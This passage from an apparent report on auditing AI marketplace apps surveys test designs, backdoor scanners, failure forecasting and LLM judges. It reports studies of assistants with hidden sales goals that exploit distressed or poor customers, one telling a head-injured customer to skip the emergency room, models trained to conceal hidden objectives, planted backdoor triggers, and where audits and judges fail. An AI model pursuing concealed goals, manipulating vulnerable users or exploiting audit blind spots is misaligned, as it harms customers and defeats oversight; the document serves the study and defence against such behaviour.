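A matched pair is two conversations that are identical except for one attribute. The auditor checks whether the replies differ in a way that the attribute shouldn't cause. This can expose misbehaviour that isn't obvious from either reply alone. For example, an app's recommendation of a single brand of baby monitor may look reasonable on its own, but suspicious if the same app compares five brands when asked about toasters.

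*The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested assistants that had a hidden sales goal, using pairs of inputs that differed by one sentence. The assistants exploited a customer's circumstances 10.4 percentage points more often when the customer said money was tight than when they said it was not an issue.

A single pair of conversations can be enough if the app always fails in one version and never in the other. If the attribute only changes how often the app fails, the auditor needs many more pairs, because a model's replies also vary by chance. For example, the auditor needs about 200 conversations of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the failure rate from 10% to 20%.

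With ten attributes of four values each, the auditor could hold one baseline conversation and then change one attribute at a time, which takes 31 conversations. This reaches every single-value trigger and shows which value is responsible, but it misses most triggers that need two values together. If a coach gives dangerous advice only to older users who write in Polish, and the baseline user is a young English speaker, none of the 31 conversations will combine the two.

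### Covering every pair of values

A covering array is a set of tests in which every possible pair of attribute values occurs at least once. Ten attributes with four values each form 720 such pairs. Each test covers 45 of them, so the auditor needs at least 16 tests.

An auditor can cover all 720 pairs with 28 tests. The first 16 come from an orthogonal array, a standard design that covers every pair among five of the attributes. The auditor matches each of the other five attributes with one of the first five and gives it the same value number in all 16 tests. This leaves only the pairs in which two matched attributes have different value numbers. Twelve more tests cover these. In each, the first five attributes all take one value number and the other five all take a different one, with one test for each ordered combination.

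The 28 tests would therefore include the older user who writes in Polish, and they take less effort than changing one attribute at a time. They don't immediately show which pair of attributes caused a failure, so the auditor has to follow up with matched pairs.

Software engineers use covering arrays because many faults in conventional programs depend on only one or two settings, but failures in AI apps may be more complicated. The 28 tests contain at most 44% of all possible combinations of three values, and a given pair may appear in only one test. If the app fails only one time in five when that pair is present, the auditor would have to run the whole array 14 times, or 392 conversations, for a 95% chance of seeing the failure.

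Testing all 100,000 apps in the running example with this array would take 2.8 million conversations, nearly three times the budget. Testing only the apps flagged by a screen like the one in the previous section would fit the budget. That screen left 197 conversations for each flagged app, enough for seven complete rounds. But someone still has to choose the attributes, and a covering array doesn't help find a trigger that depends on an attribute left off the list.

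### Crawling from topic to topic

*Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (Rager, Wendler and colleagues, 2025) describes a crawler that builds its own list of topics a model refuses to discuss. The crawler uses prefilling: it writes the start of the model's reply, in this case the opening of a list of forbidden topics, and lets the model continue. It keeps up to ten topics from each list and discards duplicates. It then has the model write six requests about each new topic and checks whether the model refuses at least half the time. Refused topics become the starting points for further lists.

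The researchers tested the crawler on Tulu-3-8B, whose public training data covers 36 kinds of request the model should refuse. With 1,000 prompts, the crawler found 30 of these according to the study's category counts, or 31 according to its abstract. Asking the model directly for its forbidden topics found nearly as many, 28, with fewer prompts.

The crawler was more useful on DeepSeek-R1-70B, where it uncovered refusals on subjects sensitive to the Chinese Communist Party that direct questions had missed. The search company Perplexity had released a version of this model meant to be free of such censorship, and had found none using its own fixed set of tests. The crawler still found refusals on politically sensitive subjects in a compressed copy of that version.

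Platforms can prefill their own models' replies, but a visitor to the ChatGPT website can't. An auditor would also need to replace the refusal check with one for the misbehaviour in question. Crawling works because one sensitive topic tends to lead to others, but a dishonest builder can choose a topic with no such connections. For example, finding honest advice on toasters and kettles would not lead a crawler towards baby monitors.

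### Auditing agents

An auditing agent is a language model that sends messages to an app and bases each new message on the replies. It can hold a long conversation and play the pupil who keeps insisting, which a fixed list of prompts can't do. Anthropic's free tool Petri uses such agents to test a suspicion about a model within minutes.

Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an agent that holds hundreds of conversations in parallel. The agent found seven of ten behaviours that researchers had implanted in test models. With only ten behaviours tested, its true success rate on similar problems could plausibly be from about 35% to 93%.

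That rate also depends on how a behaviour got into the model. In the *AuditBench* experiments, behaviours learned from invented documents were easier to find than those learned from example conversations, and training a model not to confess could make the audit harder. Some tools that worked well on their own didn't help the agent when it had to decide how to use them. Better tools may therefore not improve the agent, so a platform should test the complete agent on known failures.

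Human auditors can also fail, as *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) found in an experiment. The researchers trained a model on invented documents about 52 supposed biases in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. One was a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained the model to do whatever it had learned that reward models favour, and to conceal this. Four teams who knew nothing about the training tried to discover the hidden objective.

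Three teams had access to the model's training data and its weights, the numbers it learned during training. All three succeeded, after 1.5, 10 and 31 researcher-hours. The fourth team, which could only send messages to the model, failed after more than 70 researcher-hours and identified fewer than 15% of the model's odd behaviours.

The training data seems to have mattered more than the weights. One successful team, which used the model only by sending it messages, found suspicious phrases that it could then search for in the data. Marks and colleagues caution that four teams of different sizes and backgrounds are too few for firm conclusions. The teams' task was also harder in one respect than an app audit, because they had to explain the model's behaviour, whereas an auditor needs only one clear failure to show that an app is defective.

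An agent's invented users can be unconvincing, and a model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use. Lim and Neo therefore started from 100 real coding sessions. They cut each session at a suitable point and had an agent continue it for up to three exchanges, writing the user's messages and the tool results. When a judge compared transcripts with other real sessions, it picked the continued sessions as more realistic 42% of the time and the original sessions 43% of the time. It picked scenarios that the agent had invented from scratch only 29% of the time. In 900 audits, no model stated outright that it was being tested.

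A platform can continue its users' real conversations if its privacy rules allow this, whereas an outside auditor has to rely on public collections. Continuing ordinary conversations could bring up details that an auditor wouldn't think to invent.

### Reconstructing a trigger from the weights

An auditor with a copy of the model can sometimes recover a trigger without guessing it. Bullwinkel and colleagues built a scanner that relies on models' tendency to memorise the examples used to plant a backdoor. The scanner gives the model only the marker that normally precedes a user's message, and the model then generates text that often repeats those examples. After 510 attempts with different settings, the scanner looks for phrases that recur.

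The scanner then places each candidate phrase in front of ordinary prompts and looks for signs of a backdoor. For example, when the trigger is present, the model's output usually becomes more predictable and the rest of the prompt influences it less. Finally, the scanner checks whether any of the ten best candidates substantially changes the model's replies.

The scanner detected 36 of 41 models with a backdoor that produced a fixed output, and five of six models that wrote insecure code in response to a stated year. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so few models, the false alarm rate could still be as high as 21% by the calculation used for clean conversations.

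*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) presents a method that examines a model's weights without running the model and ranks every token in the vocabulary as a possible part of the trigger. On two small models, it identified a token from the trigger phrase for all 14 ordinary backdoors.

Both methods work best when the trigger is a particular piece of text. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a backdoor that responds to users who write obsessively about Harry Potter. When the affected model wrote freely 512 times, only one output related to the backdoor, and that output would not have triggered it. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to recover triggers defined by their meaning, such as the year being 2028, when they already knew what the backdoor did. They succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

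These scanners wouldn't find the shopping adviser's trigger, which is in the builder's instructions, not the model's weights. But a marketplace can use them to check the models that apps run on, and needs to scan each model only once, however many apps use it.

### What directed tests can gain

In the running example, ten random conversations with every app find about one of the 100 defective apps. If directed tests raise the chance of a failure in each conversation with a defective app from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 20, ten tests catch a defective app with probability 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. The audit therefore finds about 40 of the 100 with the same million conversations. Random testing would need about 513 conversations per app to match that detection rate.

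Combining directed tests with a screen saves even more conversations. With the previous section's screen, ten directed tests of each flagged app take about 51,000 conversations and find about 32 defective apps.

The 1 in 20 hit rate is an assumption, and an average can be misleading. The table shows three ways directed tests could average a hit rate of 1 in 20 across the 100 defective apps.

| Defective apps that the tests can expose | Hit rate for those apps | Found with ten tests each |
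|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 20 | 40 |
| 50 | 1 in 10 | 33 |
| 10 | 1 in 2 | 10 |

In the last row, the auditor would see many failures, but nearly all would come from the same ten apps. More tests of the same kind would find nothing else. The auditor would do better to write different kinds of prompts or keep some conversations random. Using one conversation in ten for random sampling reduces the number found in the first row only from 40 to 37.

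### Why a hit rate is not a failure rate

An app that fails in 1 of 20 directed tests doesn't necessarily fail in 1 of 20 ordinary conversations. The fitness coach, for example, fails in about 20% of tests that mention chest pain but in only 0.1% of ordinary conversations. In the audit by Lim and Neo, the share of sessions with the targeted misbehaviour ranged from 1% to 94%, and the scenario affected it far more than the model did.

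An auditor can sometimes convert one rate into the other. If the platform's traffic shows how often chest pain comes up, and the test prompts are typical of those conversations, the auditor can multiply that frequency by the hit rate to get the failure rate due to chest pain. The result excludes failures from any other triggers the coach may have. The conversion is much harder for a failure that an agent found after adapting its questions over several turns, because nobody knows how often a real user would have the same conversation.

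Directed tests don't reveal the prevalence of defective apps either. Finding 40 defective apps could mean that the marketplace has 100 and the audit caught 40% of them, or that it has 400 and the audit caught 10%. The auditor can't tell which is right without measuring the audit's detection power separately.

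## Can tests that find no failure still forecast one?

Tests that find no failure can sometimes still forecast one, because an app may give an acceptable reply to a message that had a small chance of producing a bad one. An auditor who can measure that chance learns more than a count of clean conversations would show. The rule of three gives the same upper limit on the failure rate for 1,000 clean conversations whether the app could never have failed in any of them or came close to failing in several. Forecasting methods use that difference, and are most informative about failures from the base model. They provide almost no information about a planted trigger that the tests didn't include.

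### Extending the pattern of near misses

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) start from queries (single messages to a model) that have so far received safe replies. Most of these queries have a tiny probability of eliciting misbehaviour, but a few have a larger one. The highest probability among 1,000 queries is usually above the highest among 100, and the researchers found that it grows fairly regularly as the number of queries rises.

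Let *q* be the elicitation probability of one query. The method converts it into a score,

ψ = −log(−log *q*)

where the logarithms are natural. A higher score means a higher probability. For each of the ten highest scores, the researchers then estimate *S*, the share of queries that score at least as high. Among 1,000 queries, *S* is about 1 in 1,000 for the highest score and 1 in 100 for the tenth highest. They fit a straight line to these ten points,

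log *S* = *a*ψ + *b*

and extend it. To forecast the worst of 100,000 queries, they set *S* to 1 in 100,000, solve for ψ and convert the result back into a probability.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample. For many distributions, the largest value follows one of three patterns as the sample grows. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel pattern, for which log *S* is nearly a straight line at high scores. They justify this partly by analogy with how a model's errors shrink during training, so the assumption needs checking against data. The double logarithm also ensures that every score converts to a probability below 1, however far the line extends.

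Suppose a platform measures the probability that the maths tutor will accept a wrong answer in reply to each of 1,000 messages from pupils. The highest probability is 0.001 and the tenth highest is 0.0001. For simplicity, the ten highest scores lie exactly on the line log *S* = −8.0ψ − 22.4.

| Number of messages | Score of the worst | Its elicitation probability | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −2.22 | 0.0001 | Measured |
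| 1,000 | −1.93 | 0.001 | Measured |
| 10,000 | −1.64 | 0.006 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | −1.36 | 0.021 | Forecast |

If the platform had sent each of the 1,000 messages once, it would have had less than a 10% chance of seeing a failure. The forecast for the worst of 100,000 messages is about a 2% chance of failure. The total risk is much larger because many other messages have smaller chances of failure. According to the same line, the 1,000 riskiest of those 100,000 messages have about a 40% chance of producing at least one failure between them.

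The forecast depends heavily on a few measurements. If the highest probability in the test had been 0.002 instead of 0.001, and the other nine had stayed the same, the forecast for 100,000 messages would have been 4.9%.

### How accurate the forecasts have been

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. A language model wrote 100,000 queries for each. The researchers fitted the line to between 100 and 1,000 of these, then forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. Across all settings, 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. The share was 86% when they used 900 queries to forecast the highest probability among 90,000.

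About 34% of the forecasts were too low, which is the more dangerous error. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores rather than just the highest, produced forecasts that were too low 72% of the time.

However, some of the line's forecasts were far off. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72% figure, those that missed by more than a factor of ten must have missed by a factor of more than 1,000 on average. Larger tests reduced the average error, from about 2.0 orders of magnitude with 100 test queries to about 1.3 with 1,000.

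In most of these trials, the researchers wrote one harmful sentence for each topic and calculated how likely the model was to produce exactly that sentence. This shortcut takes a single pass through the model, because a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, but it ignores other ways of giving the same information. In a smaller experiment, they drew at least 100 replies to each query from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted those that contained a key term. In that experiment, 75% of the time, the forecasts correctly predicted when the worst query's chance of failure would exceed 50%.

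An independent test was less encouraging. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) applied the method to real user messages marked as toxic and measured the probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The worst-case forecast was too low for all eleven models. In one example, chosen to illustrate a large error, a forecast from 250 messages was 1.8 orders of magnitude below the highest probability among 2,050 other messages.

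The source of the queries may explain much of the difference. Jones and colleagues had one model write all the queries on a topic from the same instructions, whereas real users write about many subjects in many styles. An app's ordinary traffic is more like the real users' queries, so a platform should probably expect a higher rate of underestimates than 34%.

### Measuring small probabilities with a less safe model

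To estimate the probability of any bad reply, rather than of one fixed sentence, a platform has to sample replies, which is slow when bad replies are rare. Angell and colleagues collected more than three million replies from each model they tested. They also found that one reply per request was a poor guide to which model was safer. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B both gave harmful replies to 1.6% of requests when they answered once, but after 10,000 replies per request, Llama had given at least one harmful reply to 74.0% of requests and Qwen to 63.9%.

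Their faster method, importance sampling, draws replies from a deliberately less safe version of the model and reweights them. To make this version, the researchers compared the model's internal activations on harmful and harmless requests. The difference between the two averages gave a direction associated with refusing, which they partly removed. With *k* replies from the altered model, the estimate is

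(1/*k*) × the sum, over the bad replies, of (probability under the original model / probability under the altered model)

Suppose 100 of 500 replies from the altered model are bad, and each was 2,000 times more likely under that model than under the original. The estimated rate of bad replies from the original model is (1/500) × 100 × (1/2,000), or 1 in 10,000. If the platform had sampled 500 replies from the original model instead, it would have had only about a 5% chance of seeing a bad one.

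If the alteration is too weak, bad replies remain rare. If it's too strong, the altered model writes replies that the original would hardly ever produce, and a few replies with large weights can dominate the estimate. Angell and colleagues therefore blended the altered model with the original, or switched back to the original partway through a reply, and chose the settings using a tenth of the requests. The resulting estimates matched those from ordinary sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer replies. The method also worked for flattery and invented facts in replies to harmless but leading questions.

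The estimate can still be too low if the altered model misses one of the ways the original fails. Suppose the fitness coach's bad advice is equally likely to be "keep running" or "take a painkiller and carry on", but the altered version almost always gives the first. The estimate will usually be about half the true value, and you won't be able to tell from the replies that anything is missing. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) explain in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* that the usual check on the weights can find no problem here, because it covers only the failures that turned up in the sample.

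Yang and colleagues also point out that Angell and colleagues could check their estimates only down to about 1 in 10,000. Yang and colleagues' method adjusts the model's weights and doesn't need examples of the bad behaviour to start from. For events with probabilities between one in ten million and one in a billion, it was on average more than 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling. But that test looked for particular words in text from two small models, and particular words are much easier to define than bad advice.

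### From one model to a marketplace

Importance sampling needs access to the model's internals, which an outsider lacks. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that avoids building an altered model. It gives more of the sampling budget to partly written replies that seem to be heading towards a failure, but it still uses the model's internal representations to identify them. A platform that rents a model from another company may get token probabilities at most.

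An outsider could estimate elicitation probabilities by asking each question repeatedly, but at the GPT Store's message limit, 100 replies to each of 100 questions would take one account 25 days. This method would also detect only fairly large probabilities. The worst message in the maths tutor example had a 0.001 chance of failure, so 100 repeats would have a 90% chance of showing no failure, which would leave the auditor with nothing to extrapolate from.

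Importance sampling estimates the risk of one query at a time, so a platform still needs a way to generalise from the queries it measures. Angell and colleagues tried this with 25 rewordings of each of 309 harmful requests. They used a random 30% of the rewordings to accurately predict the worst risk among the other 70%. However, a random split would leave nearly every request with rewordings in both groups, so the result is better evidence for predictions about new wordings of familiar requests than about new subjects.

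In the experiment closest to a marketplace, Jones and colleagues varied the app and kept the question fixed. They had a model write about 100,000 system prompts for assistants in fields such as sales, medicine and education, then asked each assistant multiple-choice questions in which one answer was misaligned, such as resisting a shutdown. Using samples of 100 to 1,000 assistants, they forecast the highest probability of the misaligned answer among up to 90,000 others. The forecasts were off by 0.05 on average, or by 0.14 when no assistant in the sample had given the misaligned answer a probability above 0.5.

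A platform could use the same approach to estimate how bad its worst app is on a standard question without testing every app. Its estimate of how many apps are bad would be less reliable. Forecasts of the share of assistants that would choose the misaligned answer more than half the time were off by about a factor of 11 on average, so if a platform forecast ten such apps, the true number could easily be one or a hundred. The assistants were also more alike than real apps would be, since one model wrote them all from a template and no builder was trying to hide misbehaviour.

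When an app uses a remote server, each sampled reply may involve a call to the builder's server, and thousands of identical calls could alert a dishonest builder. The platform could replay a stored result instead, but this would test only how the model responds to that result. Failures that need several turns are also largely untested. Angell and colleagues suggest using a simulated user, but their experiments covered only single messages.

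### Why some triggers leave nothing to extend

The forecasts depend on two assumptions, which Schwarzer and Niekum set out. The high end of the scores must continue in a straight line as far as the forecast reaches, and the test queries must include the kinds of query that carry the highest risk in real use. A bend in the line can make the forecast too high or too low, and leaving out one of those kinds of query makes it too low.

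Neither assumption requires similar queries to have similar risks. In one of Angell and colleagues' examples, rewording a request raised the estimated chance that the model Phi-4 would give a harmful reply from about 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in 1,000. A forecast can account for such jumps if the test sample includes enough rewordings of that kind, but it can't account for a group of dangerous queries that is missing from the sample altogether.

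Let ε be the share of queries that belong to such a group. Schwarzer and Niekum give the chance that *m* test queries miss the group while *N* queries in real use include it. When both come from the same distribution, it is

(1 − ε)ᵐ × [1 − (1 − ε)ᴺ]

For the shopping adviser, ε is 0.001, the share of conversations about baby monitors. If the platform tests 1,000 messages and the app then has 50,000 conversations in a month, the chance that baby monitors come up in those conversations but not in the tests is about 37%. With 100 test messages, it is about 90%. When the tests miss baby monitors, the platform would measure the adviser's probability of favouring the builder's brand only on other products, such as toasters and kettles, and find values close to zero. A line through the highest of these would forecast continued good behaviour, while the adviser misled about 50 customers a month.

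Changes in how people use an app cause the same problem. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that, with enough real queries, test traffic and real traffic can be almost identical by common statistical measures and still differ by any amount in their worst cases. A platform therefore can't validate a forecast by showing that its test queries resemble ordinary traffic on average.

Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model itself so that its highest scores follow a straighter line. In their two main experiments, this reduced the squared forecast error on new test sets by factors of 14 and about 60. A platform could try this on a base model, but the new test sets contained the same kinds of risky input as the training sets, so the training wouldn't make forecasts more reliable for a trigger that a builder invents later.

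### Which failures a forecast can anticipate

The sample apps each fail in 1 of 1,000 ordinary conversations, but they show that forecasting a failure depends heavily on its kind. The table compares an auditor who sees one reply to each query with a hypothetical auditor who knows every query's exact elicitation probability. The second auditor needs only one query that contains the trigger.

| App | Queries for a 95% chance of exposing the fault, from single replies | The same, from exact probabilities |
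|---|---|---|
| Shopping adviser | 2,995 | 2,995 |
| Fitness coach | 2,995 | 598 |
| Email assistant | 2,995 | 5 |
| Recipe converter | 2,995 | 1 |

Exact probabilities help most with the recipe converter, which has a small chance of getting any given conversion wrong. They don't help with the shopping adviser, because it always fails when the trigger is present.

In practice, the second auditor has to spend effort obtaining those probabilities. Repeated sampling would cancel the gain, because for a fixed number of messages, sending new queries from ordinary use is always at least as good. The platform saves effort only if it can calculate the probability directly, as Jones and colleagues did with fixed sentences, or use importance sampling. If the 10- to 20-fold saving carried over to the recipe converter, about 150 to 300 replies could replace 3,000. The saving would be smaller for the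 fitness coach, because the platform would spend most of its effort on messages unrelated to chest pain.

Forecasts are therefore most useful for failures that an app inherits from its base model. A tendency to give in under pressure probably affects many queries to different degrees, so a modest sample should contain near misses. The platform can also measure the tendency once in the base model and use the result as a first estimate for many apps. It would need to repeat the measurement with some of the builders' instructions in place, because customisation can amplify the model's weaknesses.

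Careless configuration gives advance warning in some cases but not others. The fitness coach's instruction never to send clients elsewhere might also affect its replies about dizziness or a sore knee, so the platform could detect a raised probability of failure there before anyone mentions chest pain. An outdated price list gives no such warning, because the app will quote the wrong price every time someone asks about an affected item and the right price for everything else.

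Planted failures are the least predictable, though a builder who plants one through written instructions to the model may leave some trace. The model could apply an instruction about baby monitors too broadly and become slightly more likely to name the builder's brand when someone asks about night lights. A platform that tracked the probability of that brand name might notice, but nobody has tested this on marketplace apps. If the builder puts the condition in the server's code instead, the server returns an honest result for night lights, and the platform can't use the model's token probabilities to predict what the server would return for a baby monitor.

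## How reliably can a judge recognise misbehaviour in a reply?

A judge that wrongly flags only one good reply in a hundred can be wrong about nearly every reply it flags. In the running example, one million test conversations contain about one failure, and such a judge would raise about 10,000 false alarms. Further checks can remove many of these, but they also discard some real failures. Most judges in published tests make mistakes more often than one time in a hundred, especially when they aren't told what kind of misbehaviour to look for.

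### From a policy to a verdict

A platform's rules are often too brief for a judge to apply consistently. For example, OpenAI's rule on romance bans GPTs "dedicated to fostering romantic companionship" but leaves unclear whether a dating-coach GPT may call a user "darling". Rodriguez and colleagues therefore expanded each rule into a list of prohibited and permitted behaviour. Their expanded romance rule prohibits simulated dates and phrases such as "I miss you", but permits general advice on planning a first date.

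GPT-4o received the expanded rule, the test prompts and the app's replies. It returned a verdict on each reply, with a short reason that a person can use to check the verdict. Judging 782 GPTs cost about $6. At the same price per reply, judging one million replies would cost about $1,550.

A zero-shot judge works from instructions alone. An auditor can instead fine-tune a model, which means training it further on labelled replies.

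### Why one reply can look harmless

A judge that reads only one reply can't recognise the shopping adviser's bias towards its builder's baby monitor, because the bias shows only when that reply is compared with the adviser's replies about other products.

The same reply can also be acceptable for one user and manipulative for another. Jiang and colleagues took replies in which an assistant pushed a product or decision, and reversed one sentence in the customer's message, for example from "money is extremely tight" to "money is not an issue". In 4,226 cases, this reversal changed the correct label. On these cases, a detector that read only the reply did no better than chance, since the same reply appeared with both labels. A detector that also read the customer's message was right 96.1% of the time. Many of the altered conversations sounded unnatural, but its accuracy was still 93.7% on those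 that didn't.

A model with a harmful instruction may still give replies that contain no misbehaviour. *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions that Prompted Classifiers Miss* (2026) describes a small model with a secret instruction to cause harm. When the model had an opportunity to misbehave, a judge rated 5.8% of its 120 sampled replies harmful, no more than without the instruction. A judge would be right to pass most of those replies.

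### An assistant with a hidden sales goal

The study by Jiang and colleagues is the closest to the shopping adviser case. The auditor sees only the conversation, not the instructions in which a business gives the assistant its hidden goal.

The researchers wrote 540 everyday decisions with two options each, such as taking a $150 travel voucher or a $420 refund. They asked each of 15 models 20 times which option it recommended. If a model clearly preferred one, they made the other option the business's goal. So if a model that had preferred the refund started to recommend the voucher after receiving this goal, it was probably following the instruction.

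Each customer message mentioned one of four circumstances: distress, lack of money, lack of knowledge, or having nobody to ask. A matched message stated the opposite. The researchers used five versions of the business's instructions. One gave the assistant no goal, and another stated a goal openly. The other three stated the goal and either told the assistant to hide it, described it as company policy, or offered points for success. The researchers collected two replies to every combination, for a total of 619,600.

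Two other language models labelled whether each reply pushed the goal, and whether it exploited the customer's circumstances by using them as a reason to accept. Expressing sympathy or explaining the costs didn't count as exploitation.

| Instruction to the assistant | Nine open models | GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-5.4-mini | GPT-6.1-sol | Three Gemini models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No goal | 13.9% | 12.2% | 2.0% | 1.4% | 7.9–16.1% |
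| Goal stated | 54.1% | 66.9% | 31.3% | 2.1% | 86.5–91.4% |
| Goal to be hidden | 26.2% | 28.2% | 10.0% | 1.4% | 30.0–58.2% |
| Goal is company policy | 62.5% | 80.2% | 26.9% | 1.6% | 89.0–95.3% |
| Points for success | 69.3% | 80.0% | 41.1% | 1.8% | 82.9–92.6% |

The table shows how often the models pushed the goal. Fourteen of the 15 followed it, and GPT-6.1-sol almost never did.

To find out whether the assistants targeted vulnerable customers, the researchers used a difference-in-differences. Let *e* be the share of replies that exploit the customer's circumstances. The targeting effect is

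(*e* with the goal − *e* without it, for vulnerable customers) − (the same difference for the matched customers)

Suppose the goal raises this share from 2% to 30% among customers who are short of money, and from 1% to 19% among those who aren't. The effect is 28 − 18 = 10 percentage points. Subtracting the 18 removes the increase common to both groups.

Twelve of the 15 models exploited distress or lack of money in this sense. When the instructions stated the goal openly, the effect in the nine open models averaged 6.7 points for distress and, as already reported, 10.4 for lack of money. Whether customers had anybody to ask made no difference, and the models exploited customers who lacked knowledge slightly less than knowledgeable ones. The newest Gemini model in the study showed larger effects of 21.6 points for lack of money and 19.4 for distress. In one conversation, it told an anxious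 customer with a head injury to go home and sleep it off, because its goal was to keep the customer away from the emergency room.

GPT-5.4-mini pushed the goal fairly often, but it exploited a customer's lack of money 6.7 points less than it exploited a customer's having money. In one case, it advised a customer who was short of money not to pay for the seat selection it was supposed to sell.

When the assistants were told to hide the goal, the open models pushed it half as often, but the effect for money stayed at 10.2 points. With this instruction, some replies read like balanced advice. One compared the costs of a $3,000 laser treatment package and ended by offering instalments to a customer on a tight budget.

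These results concern invented companies, single English messages and choices between two options. The business's goal always opposed the model's preference, so the study doesn't cover a builder who promotes a product the model would have recommended anyway. It also measured only the assistants' replies, not customers' behaviour.

### How well detectors found the manipulation

Jiang and colleagues trained detectors on replies from the open models with an openly stated goal, then tested them on other scenarios, instructions and models. The hardest task was to distinguish pushes that exploited the customer's circumstances from ordinary sales talk. Half the test replies were exploitative, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

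The best fine-tuned detector was right 79% of the time from the reply alone and 83% when it also read the customer's message. Zero-shot judges averaged 62% at most, but they were fairly small or inexpensive models, and the most capable models might have done better. However, the researchers tested only on replies that both labelling models had classified the same way, which probably left out many of the difficult ones.

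The fine-tuned detectors worked about as well on GPT and Gemini models they hadn't seen in training. They did worse on new kinds of vulnerability, and a marketplace would contain many more than the four in the study. When one of the four was left out of the training data, the chance that a detector rated a random exploitative reply above a random ordinary one fell from 84% to 73%.

Exploitation was about as easy to detect when the business's sales goal was hidden, but its source was much harder to identify. When the goal was not hidden, a detector could distinguish pushes that came from the business's instructions from those the model made on its own, with a ranking score of 94.9%. When the goal was hidden, the score fell to 61.2% for the open models and 53.3% for the others. Two people who tried the task on 50 hidden-goal replies were right 56% and 66% of the time. Adding hidden-goal examples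 to the training data raised the score for the GPT and Gemini models to 84.3%. An auditor who relies on conversations should therefore be cautious about blaming the builder. Jiang and colleagues suggest that platforms could require businesses to register their sales goals.

Detectors also missed manipulation more often when it targeted the people it was most likely to harm. In replies from the open models, the best detector missed 28.6% of exploitative pushes when the customer was short of money, compared with 10.4% when the customer wasn't. Jiang and colleagues suggest this is because sympathetic replies also mention the customer's difficulties, which makes them hard to tell from exploitative ones.

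### What other tests of judges have found

Judges recognise misbehaviour much better when they are told what to look for. In *Unknown Unknowns*, Srivastav, Pape and Schönherr (2026) created ten kinds of hidden manipulation, including covert advertising, emotional pressure and false claims of expertise. Half the test conversations contained one of them. The table shows results for four of the judges.

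| Judge | False alarms, told the kind | Misses, told the kind | False alarms, not told | Misses, not told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 10% | 12% | 19% | 20% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 15% | 7% | 66% | 2% |
| o3 | 10% | 22% | 3% | 52% |
| GPT-5.4 | 11% | 18% | 10% | 27% |

The miss rate is the share of manipulated replies that the judge fails to flag, and the false alarm rate is the share of good replies that it flags. When the judges had no description of the manipulation, o3 missed more than half of the manipulated replies, while Claude Opus 4 flagged two-thirds of the good ones. GPT-5.4, the most recent of the four judges, still missed more than a quarter of the manipulated replies.

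An auditor can't always name the misbehaviour in advance. Giving the judge all ten descriptions at once reduced o3's misses to 33% but doubled GPT-5.4's false alarms to 21%. The manipulation in these tests was deliberately obvious and appeared in a single reply, so a careful builder would probably be harder to catch.

Judges differ in whether they more often flag safe replies or miss unsafe ones. In *SARSteer* (2025), people checked 500 safety verdicts that a judge had given on replies from models that take spoken input. The judge had wrongly flagged 43 of the 314 safe replies (14%), often because the topic was dangerous, but had missed only three of the 186 unsafe ones. *UDHRBench* (2026), a test based on human rights, found that three of its judges missed violations more often than they raised false alarms. One of them, Fanar, missed about 14 violations for every false alarm in one version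 of the test.

A judge's reliability also depends on the subject of the reply. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026) compared six judges in six languages and found them more consistent about violence than about advice in regulated fields such as finance. In the group of replies that included such advice, Claude Haiku 4.5 marked most as unsafe, on the grounds that a language model shouldn't give it, while the other judges were more lenient. If an auditor used Haiku to check the fitness coach, it might flag a lot of ordinary training advice, while another judge might miss the dangerous reply about chest pain.

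People also disagree about whether a reply misbehaves, which is part of the problem. Rodriguez and colleagues' annotators barely agreed on replies to deceptive prompts. In the study of hidden sales goals, two people labelled 300 replies. Their agreement, out of a maximum of 1, was 0.90 on whether a reply pushed the goal but only 0.69 on whether it exploited the customer.

Agreement between model judges doesn't show that they are applying a human standard. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) compared people's and language models' ratings of legal reasoning. On comprehensiveness, the models agreed with each other more than the people did (agreement scores of 0.41 and 0.09), but each model's ratings were only weakly related to the people's average. The study tested legal analysis, not safety, but an auditor could face the same problem with any criterion that people interpret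 in different ways.

### The base-rate problem

Even a very accurate judge produces mostly false alarms when failures are rare enough. Suppose the judge in the running example recognises 90% of failures and wrongly flags 1% of good replies. On average it will flag 0.9 real failures and about 10,000 good replies, so only about one flag in 11,000 is correct.

In general, if a share *r* of the replies are bad, the judge recognises a share *s* of those, and its false alarm rate is *f*, the share of flags that are correct is

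*sr* / [*sr* + *f*(1 − *r*)]

If *r* is one in a million, *f* must be slightly below one in a million for half the flags to be correct. An auditor could hardly verify such a low rate. By the rule of three, the judge would have to pass about three million good replies without a false flag to show with 95% confidence that *f* is below one in a million. Even showing that *f* is below 1% would take about 300 good replies, far more than the 40 pairs Rodriguez and colleagues used to check their judge.

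The best detector for hidden sales goals did well on a test set in which 9.1% of replies were exploitative. About 65% of its flags were correct, and it found 67% of the exploitative replies. These figures imply that it wrongly flagged about 3.6% of the other replies. If these rates held in the running example, it would raise about 36,000 false alarms and have a 67% chance of catching the single failure.

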